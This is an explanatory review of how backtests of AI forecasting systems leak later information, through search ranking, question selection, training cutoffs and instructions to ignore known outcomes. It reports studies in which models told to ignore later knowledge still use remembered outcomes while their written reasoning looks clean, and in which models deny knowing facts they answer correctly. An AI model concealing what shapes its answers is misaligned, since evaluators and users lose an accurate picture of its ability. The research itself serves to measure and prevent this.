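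The null result has milder explanations. The clean set excludes every page with any later information, including the regularly updated databases and trackers that a forecaster would most want to see. The model also had to read more than 70 pages per question, many of them probably marginal. Live evaluation suggests that search can help a great deal. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the AIA system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it. Part of that gap exists because the system did worse without search than a constant 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25, but an improvement to 0.10 is hard to explain if old pages are useless. The null result probably has more to do with the pages that remained than with the value of search.

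### Old pages in today's order

Even if a tester removed every page with later text, today's search engine would still rank the remaining pages, which may explain the results of the "wuhan" search. Paleka and colleagues collected several more examples of varying strength.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, and found both kinds of leak. The first result had the wrong date and contained later information, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The second was an article on how the Electoral College works and contained no later information. They argue that it ranked so high only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They may well be right, but Congress was already counting electoral votes on 6 January before then, so an older search engine might also have ranked the article highly.

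The other examples are also conjecture. A search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, prominently returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, a year or more before Hamas attacked Israel on that date in 2023. Paleka and colleagues searched for "June 18" with the same restriction and got ordinary results about the date that didn't even mention the Battle of Waterloo, which helps their case, though it's only one comparison. A search for "Yamal" in the first half of 2022 returned, among the top five results, a Barcelona fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then an obscure 14-year-old footballer. This is probably the most persuasive example, since Yamal is also a large gas-producing region of Russia. The weakest is a search for "TV show fantasy" before 2011, which returned a discussion of *Game of Thrones*, because HBO was already making the series by then and fans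 were talking about it.

Nobody can settle these cases without the old engines, but researchers can test the mechanism on search systems they control. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, kept the documents fixed and varied only the system's memory of other queries and their results. The memory was either limited to queries from before the one being tested or could also contain later ones. In both conditions, the system could draw on at most 32 remembered queries. Access to later queries raised the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 100 by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points across 12 combinations of document collection, query order and search method. With real technical questions, in the order people had asked them, the gain was 2.7 points.

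The main experiment used a crude memory that made the search worse than having no memory. Including later queries masked between a third and a half of that harm, so a tester would have rated the memory too highly. In a second version, with a simulated record of which documents users had clicked, the memory helped, and later entries made it look more helpful than it was. Zhou and colleagues studied document retrieval, not forecasting, and did not test a commercial search engine. Their results do show that later searches can change how old pages are ranked.

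Hindsight can also enter through the encoder, the model many search systems use to convert queries and passages into lists of numbers and compare their meanings. For *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, Brini (2026) trained encoders on transcripts of calls between companies and stock analysts, with a separate cutoff at the end of each year from 2010 to 2024. When Brini built each encoder by further training the previous year's, later versions were better at finding answers in old calls than the version available at the time. Longer training didn't explain the gain, since encoders trained for the same extra time on repeated text showed no such improvement. But when Brini trained each year's encoder from scratch on an equal amount of text, the later ones had no net advantage. Later encoders also didn't improve forecasts of share returns. The leak therefore depends on how the encoder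 was trained and what the tester uses it for.

*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) reports a possible reason, based on tests of eight encoder-based search models on short factual sentences. The more strongly the underlying model predicted an answer, the higher the search model tended to rank sentences containing it, even when they stated a different fact. An encoder trained on text about Argentina's victory in the 2022 World Cup might therefore rank old articles about Argentina higher for a question about who will win. This example is an extrapolation, because the study did not test past dates.

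Filtering the text of pages cannot fix the order in which a search ranks them. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by word counts, which requires no knowledge of the world, or using an older encoder, though they accept that either method may find much less. Word counts do not solve the problem if the system also learns from its users. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same inflation with a standard word-count method. Some archives supply their own ranking for this reason.

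### Deleting the leaks

The usual fix for leaks is to have another model read the search results and discard those that contain later facts. The developers of a system presented in 2024 as a superhuman forecaster used such a filter. These filters catch most leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one that ran on results from a date-filtered search and caught 320 of 341 leaks, according to a second model that checked the results. The 21 missed leaks made up about 1.5% of the results the agent saw, but they appeared in the results for 14 of the 76 questions on which it searched the web. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 results that had passed a similar filter still contained leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 of those leaks and found none in a sample of 1,000 from the rest.

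The same filters also discard a lot of legitimate evidence. The one that caught 320 leaks also removed 577 clean results, including a page about typical weather in the French city of Dijon, which it rejected because the page mentioned June 2025. The filter in *OracleProto* deliberately removes schedules and speculation about events after the as-of date, even though a forecaster on that date could have known when an election was due and what commentators expected. If a system's score gets worse after this kind of filtering, some of the decline may come from losing such material, so a tester can't treat the whole decline as a measure of leakage.

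Deletion can also make a score better than it should be. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page may have contained misleading information before its update. Suppose that on 1 March a news site reports that two companies have broken off merger talks. In April the companies resume talks and sign a deal, and the site updates the article. A forecaster on 1 March would have read the discouraging version and given the merger perhaps a 20% chance, for a Brier score of 0.64. In the backtest the filter removes the article, and the forecaster, with no information, gives 50% and scores 0.25. The score improves by 0.39 even though no later fact has reached the system. If the original article had suggested the correct outcome, deleting it would have made the score worse.

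These errors needn't cancel out. Editors update an article when something happens and usually leave it alone otherwise, so deletion probably removes more of the early coverage of events that occurred than of events that didn't. Dropping the affected questions has a similar drawback, because the remaining questions may differ systematically from those removed. A copy of the merger article saved before 1 March would be no use, but one saved on the afternoon of 1 March would let the forecaster read the discouraging report and be misled by it, as people were at the time.

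## Questions chosen after their outcomes are known

Even if every page in the archive is exactly as it was on the as-of date, the tester in a backtest chooses the questions after the events, and that choice can reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

### What can be graded by now

Just as the visitor from 2035 gives away a "yes" by asking about alien life before 2040, a test question can give away a "no". In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She died in September 2022, so a tester in 2025 could use the question and mark "no" as correct. The tester could not have marked "yes" as correct, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until April 2026. A forecaster placed in 2021 who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore answer "no" without considering her health. In a test run in December 2026, the question no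 longer gives away the answer, because either outcome could have happened by then.

A question that resolves before its deadline is harmless if the deadline has also passed by the time the questions are chosen. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. Starship lifted off on 20 April. A tester working in 2024 would have known the answer whether or not Starship had launched by the deadline, so including the question does not reveal the outcome.

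Suppose 100 questions each ask whether something will happen before 2036, and each event has a 40% chance. Ten of the events have happened so far. The other 90 are still open, so the tester drops them and keeps the ten, all of which have the answer "yes".

| Brier score (lower is better) | Honest forecast of 40% | Forecast of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 questions resolved so far | 0.36 | 0 |
| All 100, once 2036 arrives (40 "yes") | 0.24 | 0.60 |

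The backtest ranks the two forecasters in the wrong order. It also gives the honest one a worse score than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

Scoring only resolved questions can make accurate forecasts look wrong, even if nobody exploits the selection. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. Judged on the events that had resolved so far, the forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. The effect also appears in real data from Metaculus. Of its 2,018 resolved questions in August 2024, only 35 had deadlines still to come, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Adding those 35 raised the share of events that happened, among forecasts of the same probability, by 1.47 percentage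 points. Counting open questions as "no" doesn't fix this, because their events may still happen.

### What Paleka and colleagues found in published tests

Halawi and colleagues tested a forecasting system on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in a way that made the answer deducible without forecasting. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. If the percentage applies to the 914 test questions, at least about 35 of them have this flaw.

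Halawi and colleagues noticed that an early resolution date hints at "yes". Their system forecast each question at up to five simulated dates, which they considered spacing geometrically between the question's opening and its resolution. To keep the forecast dates from revealing the hint, they used the closing date instead of the resolution date, but the hint remained in the choice of questions.

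A forecaster that moved from 40% to 100% on 3.8% of the questions would improve its average Brier score by about 0.014, nearly half of the gap between the system (0.179) and the human crowd (0.149). Nobody has shown that the system did this, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they describe improved any published result.

They found a larger share, at least 10%, in the *PROPHET* dataset (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025). That figure is for an earlier version, whose questions had resolved by August 2024. The current version uses questions that resolved on Polymarket in January 2025, so the 10% may no longer hold. But it still selects questions by when they resolved rather than when they were due, so it can include the same kind of question.

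*PROPHET* selects by outcome in a second way. Tao and colleagues wanted questions that a reader of the news could have worked out, so they had a language model estimate how strongly each article supported the answer that turned out to be correct. They put a question in the main set only if at least one article supported that answer strongly. This removes questions nobody could have answered, but it also removes real surprises, where the news of the day suggested the wrong answer or none, and a forecaster in live use has to face those too. The effect is probably small, since the filter moved only 43 of 655 questions out of the main set.

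### Questions written from later news

Forecasting platforms supply questions that people asked before the outcomes were known, but too few for some purposes. Researchers therefore also use language models to write questions from news articles published after the as-of date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) presents Daily Oracle, a benchmark of 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions generated from news published from 2020 to 2024. A model writes two questions of each type for each article, with the article's publication date as the resolution date.

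News mostly reports things that happened, such as schools closing in Nevada, and rarely mentions that schools stayed open in Washington. Questions written from news stories are therefore skewed towards events that happened, and they carry over the stories' details. One question was whether, in early November 2024, somebody would find a body in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street in Detroit. Somebody did, but nobody would have thought to ask this in October, and a forecaster asked then should have put the chance very near zero. That forecast would score almost 1, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. A forecaster who guesses that the question came from a news story says "yes" and scores almost 0. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in Daily Oracle are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective and would like a better measure.

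Dai and colleagues tried to prevent an excess of "yes" answers by telling the model to write one question with the answer "yes" and then one with the answer "no". This balances the totals, but the wording of a question can still reveal its answer. One of their published examples asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's hush-money trial would be someone other than Michael Cohen. The answer is "no", and someone who didn't already know that the witness was Cohen would be very unlikely to phrase the question that way.

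To test how well such cues predict answers, Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to answer the questions from their wording alone. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. They balanced the answers to yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same one would be right half the time.

| Question set | Classifier's accuracy | Chance |
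|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes or no | over 80% | 50% |
| Daily Oracle, four choices | up to 80% | 25% |
| Four choices, rewritten with a newer model and better instructions | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 50% |

A model this small, with no news to read, can't be doing much forecasting, but some of what it learned may not be leakage. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, noticed that when a big institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will follow through within three months almost always resolve "no". A classifier could pick up that pattern from the wording, and so could a forecaster who doesn't know the outcomes. Such patterns may account for the few points above chance on Metaculus and Manifold, but they are unlikely to explain the 80% result.

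The classifier had also seen thousands of answers from the same benchmark, unlike a model tested on it for the first time. The experiment shows that the cues can be learned, but not how much an ordinary chatbot uses them.

Dai and colleagues screened their questions by having a language model score each one on seven principles, including that nobody could have answered it for certain before the article appeared. That principle is hard to apply. When four people rated 60 questions, their agreement on it was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Another published example is a question about how many American states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, with February 2024 as the date of the report, although astronomers can calculate such paths many years ahead.

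### Companies that vanish from the record

A question set generated from later news can also miss questions that were reasonable to ask earlier. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in the first quarter of 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could have been asked to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. A generator working from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to produce that question, because reporters have stopped covering the company.

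Finance researchers call this survivorship bias. Suppose 100 companies are trading on the as-of date and 5 of them will fail within a year. A careful forecaster gives each company a 95% chance of surviving the year, and a reckless one gives each 100%. Over all 100 companies, the careful forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0475 and the reckless one 0.05, where lower is better. If the test includes only the 95 survivors, the careful forecaster scores 0.0025 and the reckless one gets a perfect 0. Forecasters then score best by ignoring the risk of failure, which is what a lender or investor most needs to know about.

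The remedy for survivorship bias is to list the companies that existed on the as-of date and ask about all of them, including any that later failed or left the stock exchange. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*. They found that of 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, 26.8% acknowledged that a model might use later information and only 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias.

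### Rules for choosing questions

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question from a forecasting platform only if the tester could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues did roughly this in an earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using only questions that both resolved and were originally due to resolve between 1 May and 15 August 2024. This left just over 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, of which 242 passed a further quality check.

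Testing a model only on events after its training ended leaves fewer questions and limits how far ahead they can look. If training ended six months ago, no question can look more than six months ahead, which rules out the long-range forecasts people often want for planning. The usable period is getting shorter because developers now release models sooner after their training cutoffs and replace them sooner.

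Even after a question's deadline has passed, one answer may be easier to confirm than the other. One report is enough to show that something happened, but showing that it didn't can take a search through a whole database. Bosse and colleagues give the example of whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, which their resolving models got wrong. A tester who throws out questions that are hard to settle will probably throw out more of those whose answer is "no".

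Numerical questions have a further problem, because someone must pick the threshold. A tester who knows that British growth was 0.4% might unintentionally choose a threshold just above or below it. The question about second-quarter growth avoids this by using the previous quarter's figure, which was public on the as-of date. ForecastBench has similar templates. In one, the forecaster predicts whether a share price will be higher on the resolution date than on the day the forecast is due. Another compares the number of violent events in a country over 30 days with the average for the preceding year. If a tester applies such a rule to every country or share on a list, the outcome can't influence the questions.

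These questions are dull and test a narrow skill. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in which about half come from a single database of armed conflict. They describe large parts of the benchmark as closer to extending a data series than to general judgement about the world.

For questions written from news, the usual repair is to add mirrored versions. In *Consistency Checks*, a language model changes the key names in a question but keeps its structure, and a search-based service then looks up the answer. The Detroit question might gain a twin about another street, with the answer "no". The resulting set still doesn't reward honest forecasting. Someone who correctly gives both streets a near-zero chance gets an average Brier score of about 0.5 on the pair, while someone who says 50% to both gets 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better.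 Mirroring stops a forecaster from scoring well by always saying "yes", but it doesn't remove questions so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance.

The cleanest procedure is to write the questions first and wait for the outcomes. Bosse and colleagues had models write questions in the autumn of 2025, kept 1,499 after screening, and resolved them in January 2026. The answer was "yes" for 29.1%, close to the roughly 30% typical of Metaculus. They also stored the results of web research done in October, so that a model released later could forecast from the same material without repeating the wait of about three months.

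### How a recent question generator screens

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more careful attempts to write questions from news. The questions have short answers, usually a name or a place, so the answers cannot be skewed towards "yes". The researchers used most of the questions to train a forecasting model, OpenForecaster, and made a separate set for testing.

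The first problem was that over 40% of the selected training questions contained the answer in their text, although the instructions forbade it. A second model removed about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a search for the exact answer string caught the rest. A model trained on the unscreened questions got worse at forecasting.

For the test set, Chandak and colleagues began with 1,000 questions about May to August 2025 and dropped those that a model with web search couldn't answer. Because newspapers sometimes report events late, they used the same model to look for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and removed questions settled before the test period. Finally, they read the remaining questions by hand and kept 302, rejecting any that had several right answers, concerned something already established, were too local, or depended on events still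 to come.

The screens check for the answer in the question, but a question can reveal a lot without containing its answer. One of their validation questions, which didn't go through manual review, asks who will give Harvard one week to produce records on its exchange visitors. A forecaster learns from the question that somebody will. The rule against local stories would probably remove the Detroit trash can example, but the rules don't mention premises like the one in the Harvard question.

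Goel and colleagues also filtered the news questions for their three-month replay, and their results suggest that the wording revealed few answers. The top four models all failed on 229 of the 330 questions.

### When the order of the systems changes

Chandak and colleagues concede that news gives a skewed sample of events and that late reporting makes some of them easier to predict, but they expect neither problem to affect comparisons between models. That is reasonable for the Harvard question, because every model is given the same premise, which makes all their scores too good by roughly the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

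It need not survive if the systems respond differently. Let $s$ be the share of flawed questions, $F$ a system's Brier score on the fair ones and $L$ its score on the flawed ones. The reported score is

$$(1-s)F + sL.$$

Suppose 10% of the questions resolved early with the answer "yes". On the remaining, fair questions, system A scores 0.134 and system B 0.149, where lower is better. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 got these scores on questions that Bosse and colleagues wrote in advance. If A gives the flawed questions a 40% chance of "yes" and B gives them 60%, A's reported score is about 0.157 and B's about 0.150. B then ranks higher despite being the worse forecaster, because it leans towards "yes". Such a lean is common. On the questions from Bosse and colleagues, the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, while 29% of the events came true.

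B can lean towards "yes" without detecting that it is in a backtest, because a developer who tries twenty versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the best backtest score may simply be selecting for that lean. Paleka and colleagues make the general point that trying to improve a system's score can unintentionally lead it to exploit such flaws.

This selection can also make comparisons with people unfair. An AI system tested afterwards might use the fact that a question was selected, but the crowd on a forecasting platform could not have, because it gave its probabilities before anyone knew which questions would resolve in time for the test.

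A tester can measure the effect of questions with late deadlines by removing them and scoring the systems again. If the ranking stays the same, the flaw has affected only the absolute scores. This check is not possible for a set like Daily Oracle, because nearly all its questions were written after their outcomes were known, and removing them would leave almost none.

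## Later events in the model's own knowledge, and telling it to ignore them

Testers usually ask only about events after a model's training cutoff, to try to avoid outcomes that were in its training data. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and that it doesn't guarantee the model has learned nothing newer. When there are too few recent events to ask about, some testers use older ones and tell the model to ignore what it knows about them.

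### What a training cutoff promises

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining, then adjust its behaviour in later stages, partly with people's ratings of its answers. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case the ratings can add small amounts of newer information. *LLMLagBench*, a project that tests models on datable news events, found that the stages often leave several partial cutoffs instead of one sharp boundary. A system prompt can add still newer facts, such as the line about Donald Trump's inauguration in the Claude app's prompt. Some developers, including Mistral, state no cutoff.

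Outsiders can't easily check a model's cutoff. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting wasn't announced until 8 November, so the model may have learned of it from text written after the cutoff OpenAI gives. But Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm this. The press was already discussing a November visit in October, and the model could have guessed the 15th as the most likely day.

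*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 questions a month instead of one. Its 9,000 four-option questions cover financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, and the model answers without any documents. Accuracy typically stays fairly steady for the months that training covered well, then falls and levels off. The researchers fit a line with those three parts and record the first month at the lower level. They repeat this on resampled questions to see how much that month changes.

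| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level | Range on resampled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

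Both OpenAI models seem to contain information from after their stated cutoffs. Sol's fitted accuracy is still above its lower level in May, three months after its stated cutoff, although the early end of its estimated range roughly matches the stated date. Astra's estimate is only one month past its stated cutoff, but it is better established because it barely changes on resampling.

Anthropic says that Haiku 4.5's general and reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, but that its training data run to July 2025. Users need the February date, but a tester has to go by the July date because the training data could include an outcome reported in May, even if the model answers most questions about May badly.

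Cutoffs also vary by topic. Haiku 5.5 reached its lower level in March 2026 for questions about market movements, in June for sectors and supply chains, and in August for macroeconomics and policy. A tester who relied on the overall cutoff of June could ask about a July policy decision that the model's training data already covered.

A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on American financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. They recommend choosing backtest periods by measured boundaries like this one. Using this boundary for a backtest on another subject would be risky, since a model that can't pick out a share price from 2022 may well be able to name the winner of that year's World Cup. Qian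 and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may differ for other kinds of knowledge.

The safest date is the model's release date, because developers rarely change a version's weights after release. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough in practice. The two rules give nearly the same date for recent models. Sol, for example, came out on 9 July 2026, less than five months after its stated cutoff.

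### What a model admits to knowing

A tester could also ask the model whether it knows each outcome and keep only the questions where it answers no. Qian and colleagues tested this with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, all as first published.

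Each fact has four prompts. The first asks the model to choose the right value, usually from four options. Of the next two, one asks the model to recall the value and the other asks it to predict the value. Both list each option twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that it is guessing. The last prompt repeats the prediction question but first tells the model to assume that today is the final day of the previous month.

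A model can get many of these figures right by repeating last month's. Qian and colleagues excluded those figures from their accuracy calculation, which left 1,340 facts. They also gave equal weight to rate rises, cuts and holds, because the Federal Reserve leaves rates unchanged in 78% of months. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 27% on the remaining facts.

GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly but claimed to know only 38%. The second percentage covers all 2,226 facts, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a comparison on the same 1,340 facts gives a similar result. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of those from the period its knowledge covers, yet answered 75% of these correctly. It denied knowing any of the later facts, but got 33% right. A tester who kept only the questions that GPT-5 says it can't answer would therefore still include many that it answers correctly.

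These denials may be honest. Picking the right share price from four options is easier than producing it, and GPT-5 was right only 59% of the time, so "I do not know" is a defensible answer. But partial knowledge of an outcome is enough to improve a forecast. For example, predicting whether a share will close above $50 doesn't require knowing the exact price.

Giving the model a past date mostly changed how it labelled its answers:

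| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, past date | Accuracy, no date | Accuracy, past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception because it claimed to know more when given a past date, but its accuracy didn't change either. In one example, GPT-5 was told to assume that it was 31 December 2020 and predict Intel's share price at the end of January. It denied knowing the outcome and chose $55.51, the correct price. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time. But across all the facts from the period its knowledge covers, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions when given a past date, and 82% of those predictions were correct. Its accuracy on later facts was 39%.

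### Simulated ignorance

The FinDendro prompt asks the model to answer as it would have on a past date, but doesn't explicitly tell it to disregard later knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tests a stricter instruction, to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023. The paper distinguishes simulated ignorance, in which a tester tells a model to ignore what it learned about later events, from true ignorance, in which the model's training ended before the event. If the instruction works, a model should forecast equally well in both conditions, as long as the questions are equally hard.

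Nine models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. Each model answered under four conditions: directly or after writing out its reasoning, each with and without the instruction.

Without the instruction, the models' average Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The newer questions weren't much harder. People who forecast on Metaculus in the first two weeks after each question opened scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer. Adding the instruction closed 48% of the models' gap.

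The 48% may overstate the instruction's effect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that a model that scores worse on old questions may be imitating the mistaken expectations of the time rather than setting its knowledge aside. But some of the remaining 52% may reflect recency rather than leakage, since a model legitimately knows more about periods close to its cutoff.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where a difference of 0.111 remained. Li and colleagues suggest that the heavy coverage of elections and wars makes models' knowledge of them harder to suppress. If so, the instruction is least effective for the events people most want forecast.

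Written reasoning ought to make violations visible. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' reasoning for references to anything after the date in the instruction, and on a sample of 36 its verdicts matched human ones 94% of the time. Nearly all the reasoning passed:

| Models | Reasoning with no later reference | Gap when answering directly | Gap after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
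| Three trained to reason at length | 98.8% | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six others | 98.2% | 0.064 | 0.067 |

With the instruction in place, the gaps between simulated and true ignorance are larger for the reasoning models, whose explanations are slightly cleaner. Li and colleagues' explanation is that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to construct acceptable arguments for answers they remember. The researchers didn't test this, and the reasoning models may just remember more. The difference in cleanliness is too small to explain anything. More importantly, about 98% of explanations passed the check in both groups, yet a substantial gap remained.

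A reviewer can easily spot leakage when a model cites later events, but not when its answer would also be reasonable without them. Despite the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, and explained that wars rarely stop so quickly. Li and colleagues suspect that it knew the outcome. It may have, but 4% was also a sensible forecast, so this answer alone can't show whether it did.

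GPT-5.1 has a stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and Li and colleagues place DeepSeek-V3.2's a few months later. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions doesn't come from being a better forecaster in general.

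This comparison depends on DeepSeek's cutoff, which the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If December is right, some of the questions may have resolved after DeepSeek's training ended. Qian and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff. In their measurements, its knowledge of financial figures ends in the third quarter of 2024, as GPT-5's does. The scores suggest it still knew about that autumn's elections and ceasefires, but the dates alone don't establish this.

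Li and colleagues' list of questions whose answers were unknown to Gemini 2.5 Pro also includes one on whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. The answer was "yes", so the ceasefire came before the January 2025 cutoff they give for that model. Misclassifying questions in this way would make the gap look smaller than it is, so it doesn't undermine the main result.

Remembering outcomes doesn't always improve a model's forecasts. In *FinCutBench*, GPT-5.6-Sol recalled 87% of companies' quarterly earnings figures from before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% from after it had levelled off. The researchers also gave it accounts from before each quarter and asked for a forecast. Its errors grew between the two periods, but not detectably more than those of an older model used as a control. This test was small, covering 50 companies. But when models ranked American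 shares and funds by expected return, their advantage over the same control shrank sharply after their knowledge ran out.

### Checking the explanation claim by claim

If an instruction isn't enough, a tester can check what the model writes. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split an explanation into single factual claims, and a second model sorts them into nine types. Some types need no further checking. A definition is always safe, and a statement of the outcome is always a leak. For the others, the checker looks for the earliest date the public could have known the claim, and searches the web if the date the model gives looks wrong. A vague date such as "2023" counts as 31 December 2023.

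The next step measures how much each claim matters, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The researchers re-run the model with different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average change in the prediction score when that claim joins the others, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. With $\ell_i = 1$ for a leaked claim and 0 for a clean one, the leakage rate is

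$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

Suppose an explanation has one clean claim and one leaked claim. The clean claim alone raises the prediction score by 0.1, the leaked claim alone raises it by 0.4, and both together raise it by 0.4. If the clean claim comes first, it adds 0.1 and the leaked claim adds 0.3. If the leaked claim comes first, it adds 0.4 and the clean claim adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the clean claim adds 0.05 and the leaked claim adds 0.35, so the leakage rate is 0.35 out of 0.40, or 87.5%.

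One real question, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla. The model Qwen3.5-35B gave an explanation with seven claims. Three described events in August. Three described a settlement with the American financial regulator. The model dated the settlement to late August, but a search showed that it came on 29 September. The last claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which reveals the answer. The leakage rate was 46%.

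TimeSPEC, the forecasting system that Zhang and colleagues built around these checks, works as follows:

1. The model searches with a date filter, then drafts a forecast with an explanation.
2. A supervising model checks the claims and discards the leaked ones.
3. If there were any leaks, the model searches again and writes a new explanation, which the supervisor also checks.
4. The model makes a final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the surviving claims.

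Zhang and colleagues tested four methods on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the training cutoffs of all three models they used. The table gives the leakage rate followed by the Brier score, where lower is better:

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and claim check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
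| Instruction and search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the leaked claims that search had introduced and, with Qwen and Kimi, kept much of search's benefit. It is less clear whether TimeSPEC deals with the model's memory. Without search, the claim check cut Qwen's leakage rate by more than two-thirds but barely changed its Brier score. Either the leaked claims had little influence on the forecasts, or the model's memory affected the forecasts without appearing in the explanations. The second possibility is serious because Li and colleagues found a gap even when explanations were clean.

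Zhang and colleagues argue that no unchecked knowledge can influence TimeSPEC's final forecast, because the last prompt contains only checked claims. But the model that reads the prompt still has everything it learned in training. The only safeguard against its using that knowledge is an instruction to use only the evidence provided, which is another form of simulated ignorance.

The leakage rate can also miss memorized outcomes. It measures how much the claims change the prediction the model makes without them. If a model has memorized an outcome well enough to predict it without any claims, that baseline prediction already reflects the memory, so the memory doesn't count as leakage.

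The claim check can still change forecasts a great deal. In one task, Qwen had to rank five companies from the same sector by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a period dominated by the COVID-19 pandemic. Random ranking averages 0.5 on this task. Qwen scored 0.704 with the instruction alone, 0.602 with the claim check and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic.

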